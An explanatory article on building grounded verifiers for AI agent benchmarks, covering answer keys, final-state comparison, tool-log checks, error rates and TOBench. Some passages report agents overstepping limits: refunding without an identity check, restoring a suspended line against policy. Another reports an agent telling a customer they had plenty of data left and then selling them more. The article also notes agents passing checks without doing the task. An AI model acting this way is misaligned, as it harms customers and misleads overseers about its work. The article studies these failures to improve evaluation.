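# Executable verifiers for AI agent tasks: checking the run, the files and the tool log instead of matching a fixed answer

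## Answer keys, verifiers and the records an agent leaves

An AI agent is a language model that completes a task over several steps by using tools, which are functions in other software, such as searching a calendar or sending an email. Researchers measure how well an agent works by giving it a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks, and counting how many it completes. A person can check a few dozen runs, but benchmarks contain hundreds of tasks, and developers repeat them for every new model, often several times, because an agent that succeeds once may fail on the next attempt. Some developers also use the results in training, rewarding the model for each run that passes. At that scale, a program has to decide whether the agent did what the user asked.

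A program that checks an agent's work can compare the agent's final answer with one written in advance, or it can examine what the agent did and what it left behind.

### One office task and its records

*WorkBench* (Styles, Miller and colleagues, 2024) tests agents in a simulated office with a calendar, an inbox, website statistics, a customer list and a project board, which they can read and change using 26 tools. In one task, the agent must email Sarah about a catch-up if she and the user have not met in the last week. To decide, it has to search the calendar and work out how long ago they last met. In the example, they last met eight days ago, so the agent sends the email and tells the user that it has.

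A run like this leaves several records. Each time the agent uses a tool, it makes a tool call, which consists of the tool's name and its arguments, such as `send_email` with an address, a subject and a body. The tool log records those calls in order, with their arguments and results. The trajectory is broader and includes every message, every action and what the agent observed after each action. The workspace is the set of files and other artifacts that the agent can read and change. The final state is the condition of the workspace, databases and applications when the run ends. Here, it is the office as it was before, plus one email to Sarah. The final answer is the agent's last message, which reports that the email has been sent.

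An answer key is a reference answer, stored in advance, that a program compares with the agent's final answer. A verifier is a program that reads the records of the run and returns pass or fail, and each condition it tests is a check. A verifier for the Sarah task might contain four checks: the databases show exactly one new email, the recipient is Sarah, the text proposes a meeting, and nothing else has changed. Most of these take only a few database queries. It is harder to determine in code whether the text proposes a meeting, so the verifier can use a model judge for that check. A model judge is a language model (with vision, if the evidence is an image) that returns a verdict.

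None of the four checks depends on the agent's closing message. That makes the verifier grounded: its checks rest on what the run did and produced, whatever the agent says about it. The illustration in Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from the company behind the Claude models, is a flight. The agent may end with "Your flight has been booked", but what counts is whether the airline's database holds a reservation. (Anthropic's engineers call the verifier a grader, the trajectory a transcript and the final state the outcome. Usage varies from paper to paper.)

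Many agents now reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic announced in *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (2024). With MCP, developers don't have to build a custom connector for every data source. The maintainers' Model Context Protocol (2026) release post reports close to half a billion monthly downloads of the main software kits. Under the current Model Context Protocol (2026) specification, a tool call is a structured request with the tool's name and arguments, and the reply contains the result and an error flag. Storing the request and reply together creates a tool log entry.

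### Where an answer key is enough

*GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) is a benchmark of 466 questions for AI assistants, all scored with answer keys. The keys can work because each question has one short factual answer. One question asks for the enrollment of a clinical trial on the bacterium H. pylori in acne patients, as listed on the US National Institutes of Health website. The key is 90. An agent may have to search, open several pages and read a table to find the answer, but the scoring program ignores these steps. It standardizes the format of the final answer according to its type (a number, a string or a list) and tests whether it equals the key.

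The question writers chose questions with a single correct answer and fixed the answer's form in advance. A standing instruction tells the agent to finish with a number, a list or as few words as possible, and normally to leave out units and articles. Harder questions add further rules. One about NASA astronauts requires a last name, a semicolon, and a number of minutes with commas as thousands separators. The printed key, "White; 5876", has no comma, so an agent that follows the question exactly is marked correct only if the scoring program ignores the difference.

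The answers are also hard to get without doing the work. Mialon and colleagues picked ones that should not appear in plain text in a model's training data, and they compare the design to proof of work, where a computer must solve a laborious problem whose solution is quick to check. A correct short answer is therefore fair evidence that the agent completed the steps needed to reach it.

GAIA leaves out tasks that require an agent to act on the world, so that test runs don't spam live sites. An agent clicks through websites but never has to upload a file, post a comment or book a meeting.

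### When the product is something other than an answer

In *Gaia2*, Froger, Andrews and colleagues (2026), some of whom had worked on GAIA, take up what GAIA left out. They argue that exact matching suits search-style tasks but lacks flexibility in format and content. Their benchmark simulates a smartphone. One task asks which city most of the user's friends live in, with ties going to the first city in alphabetical order so that there is only one correct answer. Another asks the agent to make every contact aged 24 or younger one year older. The result of that task is an altered address book. "Done" would be a perfectly good final answer, but it wouldn't show whether the agent had changed the contacts correctly.

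Froger and colleagues separate read actions, which only retrieve information, from write actions, which change something. Their verifier compares every write action with a set that human annotators specified, and it does not limit read actions.

WorkBench instead compares the final state of all five databases with the state they should be in. For example, an agent asked to put a task for Sam on the "Front end" board first types "Front End", gets an error message that names the right board, and tries again. A program that required one exact sequence of calls would fail this run because of the extra call, even though the task ended up on the right board. However, as Styles and Miller (2026) point out in *WorkBench Revisited*, a state comparison cannot grade a pure question, because answering it changes nothing in the databases. An answer key can check an answer such as the name of the city,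 but it would not detect the altered address book.

Unlike an address book or a project board, a slide deck has no single correct final state. Two people may each turn the same sales report into ten good slides with hardly a sentence in common, so no stored deck could serve as the answer key for both. The task writer can instead specify conditions: the file opens, it has no more than ten slides, the chart totals match the spreadsheet, and no text runs off the edge. To check the last condition, a program may have to render the slides as images and pass them to a vision model that judges them. *TOBench* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) pairs each task with a verifier of this sort, "an executable program over the realized trajectory and artifacts".

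When an agent's task involves a conversation, a verifier may need to check the transcript as well as the final state and the tool log. Anthropic outlines such a verifier for a support agent handling a frustrated customer's refund. It checks the final state to confirm that the ticket is resolved and the refund processed, and the tool log to confirm that the agent verified the customer's identity, refunded no more than 100 and sent a confirmation. The conversation must take at most ten turns, and a model judge reads it to assess whether the agent showed empathy, explained the resolution clearly and followed the policy it had looked up. A verifier that checked only the database would miss a serious lapse such as failing to verify the customer's identity, because the refund entry would look the same.

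### An older relative: tests on code

Code generation researchers had met this problem earlier. They used to score a generated program by how closely its text matched a reference solution, using either exact match or BLEU, which measures overlapping phrases. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, objected that a reference solution cannot account for the huge number of programs that do the same job with different code. Following earlier work on machine translation of code, they counted a sample as correct if it passed unit tests, which are small programs that call the code with known inputs and check the outputs. They thought the best argument for this was that human developers judge code the same way.

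Coding agents are still graded by running tests on their code. SWE-bench Verified gives agents real problem reports from popular Python projects, and, as Anthropic describes it, a fix passes only if it repairs the failing tests without breaking the ones that worked. An executable verifier for office work applies the same idea to emails, bookings and slides, but somebody has to write the tests because this work doesn't come with any.

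### WebArena's mixed scheme

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023) combined several of these methods in *WebArena*, a benchmark for agents that use a web browser. They hosted working imitations of a shop, a discussion forum, a code-sharing site and a store's back office, and wrote 812 tasks for them. WebArena scores the result of each task, using a method that varies with the task. Many earlier benchmarks instead compared the text of the agent's actions with a reference sequence, which penalizes any other way of reaching the same result.

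| Task | What the program reads | Condition for a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Name the customer with the most cancellations | Final answer | Exact match: the answer equals "Samantha Jones" |
| Find the name and email address that go with a phone number | Final answer | Required substring: the answer contains "Sean Miller" and "sean@gmail.com" |
| Compare walking and driving time between two places | Final answer | Model-judged match: GPT-4 finds the answer equivalent to "walking: 2h58min" and "driving: 21min" |
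| Open the merge requests assigned to the user | Final web address | The address equals that of the filtered list |
| Ask on the forum whether one needs a car in New York | Address and text of the newest post | The address contains "/f/nyc" and the text contains "a car in NYC" |

Exact match, required substring and model-judged match are all answer keys, each more tolerant than the one before. Zhou and colleagues added the model judge because "2h58min" and "2:58" are the same duration, and because an answer might contain two correct times but assign them to the wrong means of transport.

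The program for the forum post is already a small verifier. Its author writes a locator that fetches the relevant content through a database query, a call to the website's API or a line of JavaScript on the page. The author then lists the words that this content must contain. The last step is still a string match, but the string comes from the website instead of the agent.

Some WebArena tasks are impossible on purpose, such as finding a contact number that the shop does not publish. The answer key for these tasks is "N/A", and the agent should say that the task cannot be done.

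*WebChoreArena* (Miyai, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) later used the same scheme to test newer agents on 532 new, more tedious tasks on the same websites, under the names `string_match`, `url_match` and `program_html`. It kept the scheme but tightened the task wording, for instance by telling the agent to provide only the answer when the program would check for an exact match.

### Two kinds of wrong verdict

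Miyai and colleagues were concerned about a WebArena task to buy the highest-rated product in a category for under $20. The stored answer is that the website cannot sort by rating and the category holds too many products. An agent bought a product with a 100% rating anyway, and the program marked the run wrong. If the purchase was what the user wanted, this is a false rejection, meaning a fail verdict on a run that did the task.

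A false acceptance is a pass verdict on a run that did not do the task. If Sarah and the user had met on Tuesday, for example, the correct final state would be an unchanged office, so a check of the final state alone would pass an agent that crashed at its first step. In the original WorkBench, 18% of the tasks call for no change.

In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) distinguish outcome validity from task validity. Outcome validity means that the verdict is a pass if and only if the agent did the task. Task validity means that an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the skill being tested. An agent that copies the solution from a file left over from an earlier run may well produce the right result. Passing it would then be correct, but the pass wouldn't show that the agent has the skill.

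Loosening a match tends to let in wrong answers as it stops rejecting correct ones. Exact match rejects the correct answer "Ms Samantha Jones". Requiring only a substring accepts it, but would also accept an answer that says the customer is *not* Sean Miller and the address is *not* sean@gmail.com, or one that lists every customer in the shop. Zhu and colleagues include both negation and exhaustive lists in their checklist for benchmark designers. Checks on files can also reject correct work. Anthropic mentions tasks that ask for a script without saying where to save it, while the tests look in one particular place, so a correct script saved elsewhere fails.

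Such faults did little harm while agents were weak, as Miyai and colleagues say of WebArena, but they have become more serious as agents improve. In March 2024 the best agent on WorkBench completed 43% of the tasks, so a few wrong verdicts made little difference among hundreds of genuine failures. By June 2026, Styles and Miller reported that Claude Fable 5 had completed 97.7% of the tasks in a corrected version. That left 16 failures in 690 tasks, so a dozen false rejections could account for most of them.

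## What an answer, a final state and a tool log can each prove

Some wrong verdicts come from bugs in the verifier's code, which more careful programming would prevent. Others occur because the verifier doesn't receive the evidence needed to tell a good run from a bad one. Rewriting the code won't fix these unless the verifier also receives that evidence.

### Same evidence, same verdict

A verifier computes its verdict only from the evidence it receives, such as the final answer for an answer key or the contents of the database for a database check. If q(run) is that evidence and h is the verifier's program, the verdict is h(q(run)). Two runs that leave the same evidence therefore get the same verdict, and if only one of them completed the task, one of the verdicts must be wrong.

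Huang (2026), in *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance*, proves this and its converse: a rule that judges every run correctly exists if and only if runs with the same evidence never differ in whether they did the task. The converse holds because, if each group of runs with the same evidence contains only good runs or only bad ones, the rule can return the correct verdict for each group. This shows that a correct rule exists, but not that anyone can compute it.

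Randomising the verdict does not help a test that sees only the final state. *The Cognitive Continuity Test* (He and Yu, 2026) studies whether whoever submitted a change to an agent's long-term memory had the authority to make it. An authorised and an unauthorised change can leave identical memories. The paper proves that a test which sees only the resulting memory then passes both with the same probability p, even if the test involves chance. It wrongly rejects the authorised change with probability 1 − p and wrongly accepts the unauthorised one with probability p. These probabilities always add up to 1, so reducing one error increases the other by the same amount.

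A more capable judge has the same difficulty. *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge that Reads the World* (2026) distinguishes the evidence a verifier reads (q) from the program or model that reads it (h). Replacing a program with a model judge changes h but not q. If the only evidence is the answer "$120", even the best model has nothing else to judge by.

### Five refunds, graded four ways

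Suppose a travel company asks its agent to refund $120 on booking B7 after an identity check and to tell the customer the amount. The identity check is a tool call that compares the customer's details with the company's records and returns "match" or "no match". It writes nothing to the database. The table shows the verdicts of four grading methods on five runs, with the wrong verdicts in bold.

| Run | Did the task? | Answer equals "$120" | A $120 refund on B7 exists | Full before-and-after comparison | Comparison plus ordered tool log |
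|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Refunds correctly, answers "$120" | Yes | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| (b) Refunds correctly, answers "120 dollars" | Yes | **Fail** | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| (c) Answers "$120" but changes nothing | No | **Pass** | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| (d) Refunds without the identity check, answers "$120" | No | **Pass** | **Pass** | **Pass** | Fail |
| (e) Refunds correctly, answers "$120", but also cancels booking B8 | No | **Pass** | **Pass** | Fail | Fail |

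Exact match gets four of the five runs wrong. Runs (a), (c), (d) and (e) all end with the same answer, but of these only (a) did the task, so no program that reads only the answer can grade all four correctly. Exact match also wrongly rejects "120 dollars" in run (b), which a more tolerant match would fix. Both kinds of error occur in practice. In *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), grading only the reply overstated success by 10.5 to 11.0 percentage points for four systems. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) attributes 21.7% of the WebArena failures it audited to answer matching that rejected acceptable behaviour.

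Looking up the refund in the database settles (b) and (c), but it misses the cancelled booking because it doesn't check B8. A full comparison catches the cancellation because it takes a snapshot of every table before and after the run and lists each row that the agent added, deleted or changed. *Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026) grades 224 tasks this way on replicas of Slack, Box, Linear and Google Calendar. A run fails if it makes any change that the task doesn't call for, unless the change is in a field that the task writer has chosen to ignore. The task writer has to ignore some fields because a new refund may carry a timestamp that differs from run to run, and a comparison that included it would reject every correct refund. *Davinci-Tool* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) also removes such fields before comparing states.

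The full comparison still passes run (d), whose database matches that of the correct run. An identity check only reads data, so skipping it doesn't change the database. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) calls a run like (d) a "corrupt success".

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) simulates customer service for a shop and an airline. A run passes if the final database matches the correct one exactly and the agent's messages contain certain required strings. (Pysklo and colleagues describe τ-bench as checking only the target state, but by this definition it also checks the messages.) Yao and colleagues warn that a pass may be necessary but not sufficient for success, since an agent can pass after processing a return without the explicit confirmation that the shop's policy requires. Their framework can also check actions, but according to *A Matter of TASTE*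 (2026), most tasks leave such checks out of the main score.

A final-state check also passes an agent that does nothing if the correct final state is an unchanged database, as in some WorkBench tasks. In τ-bench, this happens when the policy forbids the user's request, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that returned only empty responses passed 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks.

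A verifier can use the tool log to tell (d) from (a), but it must confirm that the identity check was for the right customer, came before the refund and returned a match. Otherwise, it could pass an agent that issued the refund first and checked afterwards, or one that received "no match" and issued the refund anyway.

Huang found comparable behaviour in 456 published runs from the telecom part of τ²-bench, a later version of τ-bench. One agent read twice that a customer had used 8.7 of 15 gigabytes, told the customer there was plenty left, and then sold them another gigabyte for $2. It had obeyed the rule to check usage before selling more data. In another run, the agent looked up a suspended line, saw that its contract had ended, and restored the line against the company's policy. The benchmark gave that run full marks because it only required the agent to transfer the customer to a human.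 A program that checked the whole log against the policy found 30 such restorations, and the benchmark had passed 22 of them.

The last column of the table has no errors, but only because of which runs the table includes. An agent could check the customer's identity, refund B7 correctly and then tell the customer the refund was "$210". The database and the tool log would both be correct, so the verifier also has to check the agent's message. A complete verifier for this task therefore still contains a kind of answer key. Searching the message for "120" would accept "$120" and "120 dollars", but also "$1,120", so the program should extract the amount and compare it as a number. If the message and the database disagree about whether the refund happened, the verifier should go by the database.

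### When several outcomes are acceptable

Now suppose the company lets its agents pay refunds either to the customer's card or as a voucher. There are two correct final databases, but the stored reference contains only one. The final database has enough information to show that either refund is acceptable, but comparing it with a single reference rejects correct runs that used the other method. If a share p of correct runs end in the stored state, the comparison rejects the remaining 1 − p. With three free choices and two acceptable options for each, there are eight correct final states, so agents that chose evenly among them would fail the comparison seven times out of eight.

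Yao and colleagues solve the problem by writing each simulated customer's instructions so that policy and preferences allow only one outcome. For example, one customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange two other items, and, if only one of these is possible, prefers whichever saves the most money. To find remaining ambiguities, they ran an agent on each task, read what it did, and tightened the wording. They ran every retail task more than 40 times and inspected those with few or no passes. This takes a lot of work per task, and it would remove the freedom that some tasks are meant to give the agent.

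Zhu and colleagues recommend that the reference include every state a successful run can reach. If the list would be too long, the task writer can state conditions instead, as for the slide deck. In Yuan and colleagues' verifiers, each check returns 1 or 0 and the program multiplies the results, so the run passes only if every check returns 1. For the refund, one check could test whether exactly one payment of $120 exists for B7, by card or voucher.

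References for the agent's steps have the same weakness. *AgentLens* (2026), which scores coding agents, therefore merges two or more passing trajectories into a branching structure in which each complete path is a known good solution. This structure accepts more correct work than a single trajectory would, but an entirely new approach still won't match it until someone adds an example.

### What extra checks cost

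If a run must pass every check, each added check can increase the chance of rejecting a correct run. Suppose a verifier has seven checks, and each wrongly rejects 2% of correct runs. If the errors are independent, a correct run passes all seven with probability 0.98⁷, or about 0.868, so the verifier rejects about 13% of correct runs. To keep the total at 2%, each check would have to wrongly reject fewer than 0.3%.

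Checks for the same task often share code, so their errors may well be correlated. If all seven checks use one function to read the refund table, and a bug in it causes all of their errors, they reject the same 2% of correct runs, and so does the verifier as a whole. If a shared bug instead affects 1% of correct runs and each check independently rejects another 1%, the verifier rejects about 7.7% (1 − 0.99⁸). The most it can reject is 14%, when no two checks reject the same correct run. Huang proves the general form of this limit, that the chance of at least one requirement failing is never more than the sum of the separate chances, whether or not the failures are independent. Independent errors seldom coincide at rates as low as 2%, so the 13% total they produce is close to the limit.

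*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) warns that when a verifier awards points, a single early error can make the agent lose points under several overlapping criteria. An all-or-nothing verdict avoids this repeated penalty because failing several criteria gives the same result as failing one.

An extra check reduces false acceptances only for faults that show up in the evidence it reads. A check on the tool log catches the skipped identity check in run (d), which six more checks on the database would miss. If the log check misses a tenth of such runs, the verifier accepts that tenth, however many database checks it also runs. Because each added check may also reject correct runs, a developer who can tolerate only one more should usually choose one that reads evidence the verifier does not yet use.

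### How wrong verdicts distort a score

A benchmark score is the share of runs that pass. Let s be the share of runs in which the agent really did the task, r the false rejection rate (the share of those good runs that the verifier fails) and a the false acceptance rate (the share of bad runs that it passes). Good runs make up s of the total, and 1 − r of them pass. Bad runs make up 1 − s, and a of them pass. Adding the two gives:

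measured score = s(1 − r) + (1 − s)a

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) derives the same relation for model judges, and it holds for any grader that returns pass or fail. The measured score equals a + s(1 − r − a), which is a straight line in s. With r at 25% and a at 5%, the slope is 0.7, so a true lead of 10 points appears as 7. The measured score is too high for agents whose true success rate is below a/(a + r), here about 17%, and too low for agents above it.

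If r and a are the same for every agent and add up to less than 1, the better agent still has the higher expected score. The order can change if the rates differ between agents.

| | True success (s) | False rejection (r) | False acceptance (a) | Measured score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 40% | 25% | 5% | 0.40 × 0.75 + 0.60 × 0.05 = 33.0% |
| Agent B | 36% | 5% | 5% | 0.36 × 0.95 + 0.64 × 0.05 = 37.4% |

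Agent A is actually 4 points better than the other agent, but it scores 4.4 points lower. Its score would fall below the other agent's at any false rejection rate above 14%.

The same verifier can have different false rejection rates for two agents because the rate depends on how each agent does its correct work. If the expected answer is "$120", and a quarter of Agent A's correct runs end with "120 dollars" while Agent B nearly always writes "$120", exact match will reject a quarter of A's correct runs and almost none of B's. A benchmark's error rate averaged over many agents would hide this difference.

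Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, reports a case in which a model judge reversed the ranking of two models, though the models were answering questions rather than acting as agents. On the biology questions of the MMLU-Pro test, Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. The judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind, because the judge was much less reliable on Gemma 3's answers.

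A fault in grading τ-bench runs also changed the ranking of agents. Chen (2026), in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, found that the benchmark's grading function resets the database, carries out the reference solution in it, and leaves it in that state. This is harmless in τ-bench's own software, which does not read the database again. But Chen's software graded each run a second time after it had ended, and so compared the reference solution with itself. When Chen replayed the agents' tool calls on a clean database, overall success fell from 94.3% to 65.5%. Individual agents lost between 24 and 34 points, and a different agent ranked first. By Chen's counts, at least 91% of the runs with a wrong database had passed the database check. When *a* is that high, the line in the formula is almost flat, so all agents score about the same regardless of ability.

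In principle one can undo the distortion by solving for s:

s = (measured score − a) / (1 − r − a)

For Agent A, (0.33 − 0.05) / 0.70 again gives 40%. But estimating r and a requires comparing verdicts with human labels on a sample of runs. In one example from Lee and colleagues, where the judge passes 30% of answers, a is 30% and r is 10%, it takes about 200 labelled cases to bring the uncertainty interval below 10 points. The labels must also come from runs of the agent being scored. Correcting Agent A's score with Agent B's error rates gives 31%, which is further from the truth than the raw 33%. Fiedler observed the same effect in the biology comparison, where a correction with shared error rates widened Gemma 3's false deficit from 12.7 to 33 points.

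### What no record settles

The tool log in the refund example can prove that the identity check returned "match", but not that the person asking was the customer, because a stranger who knew the customer's details would produce the same log. Huang makes the same distinction about the telecom policy. A program can use the log to test whether an agent restored a line after reading that its contract had ended. The log can show whether the contract had really ended only if the company's records were complete and up to date.

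Some consequences also fall outside the environment that the developers record. For example, a new row in the refund table doesn't show that $120 reached the customer's bank account. Agent-Diff's replicas leave out side effects such as notifications, which Pysklo and colleagues consider irrelevant to evaluation. That is sensible for checking whether an agent filed a document correctly, but it would be a serious omission if filing the document also emailed a confidential draft to two hundred people.

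The record of a run also may not show what the customer meant. If a customer types B7 but means B8, a correct refund of B7 looks the same as if they had meant B7. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) treats such cases as two worlds in which every permitted lookup returns the same results with the same probabilities. A check that reads only the resulting transcript can't tell the worlds apart, whether it is a line in the prompt, a gate before the tool call or a verifier, and more of the same lookups won't help. Telling them apart requires new evidence. The agent could ask the customer which booking they meant, or a verifier could use a complaint that arrives the next day.

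Even a complete record can leave a question of taste unsettled. Two managers can inspect the same finished slide deck and disagree about whether it is good enough to send, so the files alone do not determine the verdict. The task writer can set a standard in advance, such as a minimum font size or a written rubric for a model judge. A pass then means that the deck met that standard, but the manager who asked for it may still dislike it.

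*Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a system in which an AI model writes verifiers, requires the model to declare a requirement unchecked when the evidence can't settle it, rather than substitute something easier to test. He and Yu provide a third verdict, "indeterminate", for cases where required evidence is missing and nothing known contradicts the claim. For the refund, a verifier could confirm the payment, the order of the calls and the amount in the message, and list the customer's true identity as unchecked.

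## TOBench: a separate verifier program for each task

Liu and colleagues released TOBench in May 2026 with 100 tasks and a separate verifier for each one. Agents work through 27 MCP servers, programs that offer tools over the Model Context Protocol. The servers provide 324 tools for jobs such as editing Office files, cutting video, transcribing speech, generating images and searching the web.

Other benchmarks had already used custom verifiers with real tools. *MCP-Universe* (2025) has 231 tasks on 11 servers and checks them with evaluators that execute code instead of model judges. *MCP-Atlas* (2026) mentions two more benchmarks, Toolathlon and MCPMark, that run dedicated verification scripts against live software. Many TOBench tasks produce visual output, such as a slide, an edited photo or a video frame, so its verifiers combine ordinary code with a vision model.

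In one task, the user is the general manager of a resort where a boy named Leo is checking in on his tenth birthday. The agent has to turn a photo of Leo into a picture of him in a spacesuit on the moon. It then has to put that picture on a welcome slide for the television in his room, along with the title "Space Explorer", a birthday greeting and the hotel's logo. The agent also has instructions that the manager never mentions, which Liu and colleagues call domain rules. The title must be in 32-point type and the greeting in 24-point, and the logo should be at the bottom and not too eye-catching. Under these rules, the agent must also study the template before it starts and check the layout when it finishes.

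### What the verifier reads and returns

Liu and colleagues write the verifier as V(τ, w, ℓ), where τ is the trajectory, w the final workspace and ℓ the tool log. It returns a list of binary results (c₁, …, cₘ), one per check, and the number of checks m varies by task. The agent passes the task only if every result is 1.

The checks test three kinds of criteria:

| Criterion | What it covers | How the verifier tests it | A requirement of this kind |
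|---|---|---|---|
| Format | File names, folders, worksheets, document sections, required fields | Code inspects the files | A wedding budget has a single worksheet, named "budget" |
| Model-judged multimodal | Layout, objects in an image, meaning of the content | The verifier renders or converts the file and asks a vision model | Two signatures sit on the right lines of a lease and cover no text |
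| Tool or result | Required tool calls, facts from searches, maps or weather services | Code reads the tool log and, if necessary, queries the tool again | A temperature in a report matches the weather service |

The wedding budget task shows how much of a spreadsheet ordinary code can check. The agent has to count the tables and chairs in a hand-drawn floor plan, leave out a table the user marked as cancelled, and calculate the cost. The correct count is 27 chairs, so the verifier can store that number as an answer key and compare one cell with it. The user also asks for Excel formulas so that the sheet can be updated later. A typed-in total would look the same on screen, but code can check whether the cell contains a formula.

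The lease is harder to check with code. The agent has to place two signature images on a scanned agreement, scale them to the length of the signature lines and save the result under a given name. An agent running on Qwen3.5-Plus spent turns 5 to 40 moving and resizing the signatures. In the final image, the landlord's signature overlapped the printed label, and the tenant's was far from its line and covered part of the footer. A check on the file's name and type would have passed this image.

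### From a request to a script

Liu and colleagues use a semi-automated pipeline to produce the tasks and their verifiers. According to Liu and colleagues' documentation for the released code, it begins with a description of every server and tool. From these, it generates possible settings for each subcategory of work and then writes easy, medium and hard tasks for them. The verifier for a task takes shape in five steps:

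1. The pipeline derives criteria from the user's request, the agent's role, the domain rules and the expected outputs. For Leo's slide, the request supplies the wording of the title, the domain rules supply the type sizes, and the expected outputs are a picture and a PowerPoint file with fixed names.
2. People review the criteria.
3. The approved criteria become an evaluation script.
4. People audit the script.
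5. Soon after an agent finishes the task, the script grades the run. It first converts the evidence into a form it can use, for example by rendering documents as images, transcribing audio and querying live tools again.

The two human steps can catch different mistakes. A reviewer of the criteria can notice a requirement that the agent couldn't have known about, or one that the user stated but the list omits. Code that implemented such a list perfectly would still give wrong verdicts. The later audit can find code that doesn't test what the criterion describes, such as a font check that reads the template's default size instead of the title's actual size.

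Some domain rules also need interpretation before anyone can write a check. The rule that a logo be "not too eye-catching" could become a limit on the share of the slide it covers, or a question for the vision model. The area limit would give the same verdict every time but would accept a small logo in glaring colors. The vision model can take color into account, but its verdict may change between runs.

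All this takes work for every task. According to *MCP-Atlas*, earlier benchmarks of this type stayed below 250 tasks because of the cost of creating tasks by hand and writing custom verifiers.

### A verifier for a slide deck

Suppose a travel agency asks for a three-slide deck, `visitors.pptx`, based on the company's template. The deck should give the latest annual visitor numbers for Lisbon and Porto, which the agent has to find by searching the web. The following pseudocode is an illustration and does not come from TOBench.

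```python
# ILLUSTRATION ONLY
# traj = trajectory, work = final workspace, log = tool log

def verify(traj, work, log):
    deck = open_deck(work, "visitors.pptx")
    if deck is None:                      # missing or damaged file
        return [False] * 6
    figures = read_figures(deck)          # {city: number of visitors}

    return [
        # 1. Format. Reads the WORKSPACE
        len(deck.slides) == 3 and set(figures) == {"Lisbon", "Porto"},

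        # 2. Format. Reads the WORKSPACE and a stored copy of the template
        same_layout(deck, TEMPLATE) and not leftover_text(deck, TEMPLATE),

        # 3. Model-judged. Reads the WORKSPACE, rendered as images
        judge(render(deck), "Is all text legible, with no overlaps?"),

        # 4. Tool or result. Reads the TOOL LOG and the WORKSPACE
        all(log.search_returned(city, n) for city, n in figures.items()),

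        # 5. Tool or result. Reads the WORKSPACE and the LIVE WEB
        all(close(n, look_up_now(city)) for city, n in figures.items()),

        # 6. Tool or result. Reads the TRAJECTORY and the WORKSPACE
        no_conflict(traj.final_message, figures),
    ]

passed = all(verify(traj, work, log))
```

Checks 4 and 5 catch different faults. If the agent invents a number that happens to be about right, the number passes check 5 but fails check 4, because no search result contains it. If the agent copies the number for the wrong year from a real page, it may pass check 4 but should fail check 5. Check 6 covers the message to the user, which might give a different number from the one on the slide.

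Small details in such a script can produce wrong verdicts. In Python, `all` returns true for an empty list, so a deck with no figures would pass checks 4 and 5. That is why check 1 requires both cities. Check 2 uses a copy of the template that the task writer stored separately, because an agent that can edit the workspace could have changed the template there. If `read_figures` can only read numbers written like "6,500,000" and the agent writes "6.5 million", the script will reject a correct deck, much as exact match rejected "120 dollars".

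### Querying live tools again

TOBench's verifiers can query a service again at grading time and compare the new result with the agent's file. This lets task writers include questions whose answers change, such as weather reports or share prices, for which an answer key would be out of date within hours. It also tests the facts in the file independently of the agent's own queries. If an agent looked up the weather for the wrong Springfield, its report would still match its tool log, so comparing the two would not reveal the error.

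The value can still change between the agent's query and the verifier's. Liu and colleagues' example commands allow 60 minutes per task, so an agent might read a share price near the start of its run and finish almost an hour later. If the price was 41.20 when the agent read it and is 41.65 at grading, a verifier with a 1% tolerance would reject the correct report. A 2% tolerance would accept it, but would also accept yesterday's price if the share had moved by less than 2% since then. For values that change this quickly, it is safer to compare the file with the result in the tool log and check there that the agent asked for the right share. A second query is more useful for facts that change slowly, such as annual visitor numbers.

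If a service returns a wrong answer, the agent and the verifier would both receive it, so querying the service twice doesn't show that it is right. The service may also be down. *MCPAgentBench* (2025) criticizes existing MCP benchmarks for relying on remote servers, because their results then depend on how stable those servers are. Web content may also change, so two agents tested on the same task a month apart may not see the same information. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that changes to the servers' descriptions and response formats may affect scores on TOBench, and they describe a trade-off between realism and reproducibility.

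Microsoft's ThinkingBox-Bench, a set of 507 tasks from five business domains, by contrast runs each agent in an isolated environment with its own simulated user. The verifier inspects the side effects of the agent's actions. Microsoft's engineers argue that grading by the final state works only if the benchmark controls the starting state and every way it can change. An isolated environment meets that condition, but it can't test whether an agent can handle current search results.

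### Scores as of May 2026

The best model in May 2026, Qwen3.5-Plus, passed 41.0% of the tasks, and people passed 94.0%. The percentages that Liu and colleagues give for each group of tasks correspond to whole numbers of passes:

| Model | Easy (39 tasks) | Medium (38 tasks) | Hard (23 tasks) | All (100 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 26 | 13 | 2 | 41 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20 | 10 | 2 | 32 |
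| Gemini 3 Pro | 20 | 11 | 1 | 32 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 20 | 9 | 3 | 32 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 20 | 8 | 3 | 31 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 20 | 8 | 2 | 30 |

The differences near the top are small for a test of this size. Treating the 100 tasks as a random sample of similar work gives a score of 41 a 95% interval of about 32 to 51. Qwen3.6-Plus passed nine fewer tasks than its predecessor, Qwen3.5-Plus, a gap that may be partly chance. Price was a poor predictor of success. On Liu and colleagues' leaderboard, the average cost per task was $0.17 for Qwen3.5-Plus and $2.62 for Gemini 3 Pro.

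These scores are for an older generation of agents. By July 2026, *E-Bench* (2026), another benchmark of agents using MCP tools, was testing GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, neither of which appears in the TOBench results. The 41.0% is therefore a poor guide to what agents can do at the end of 2026, especially since scores rose so quickly on WorkBench.

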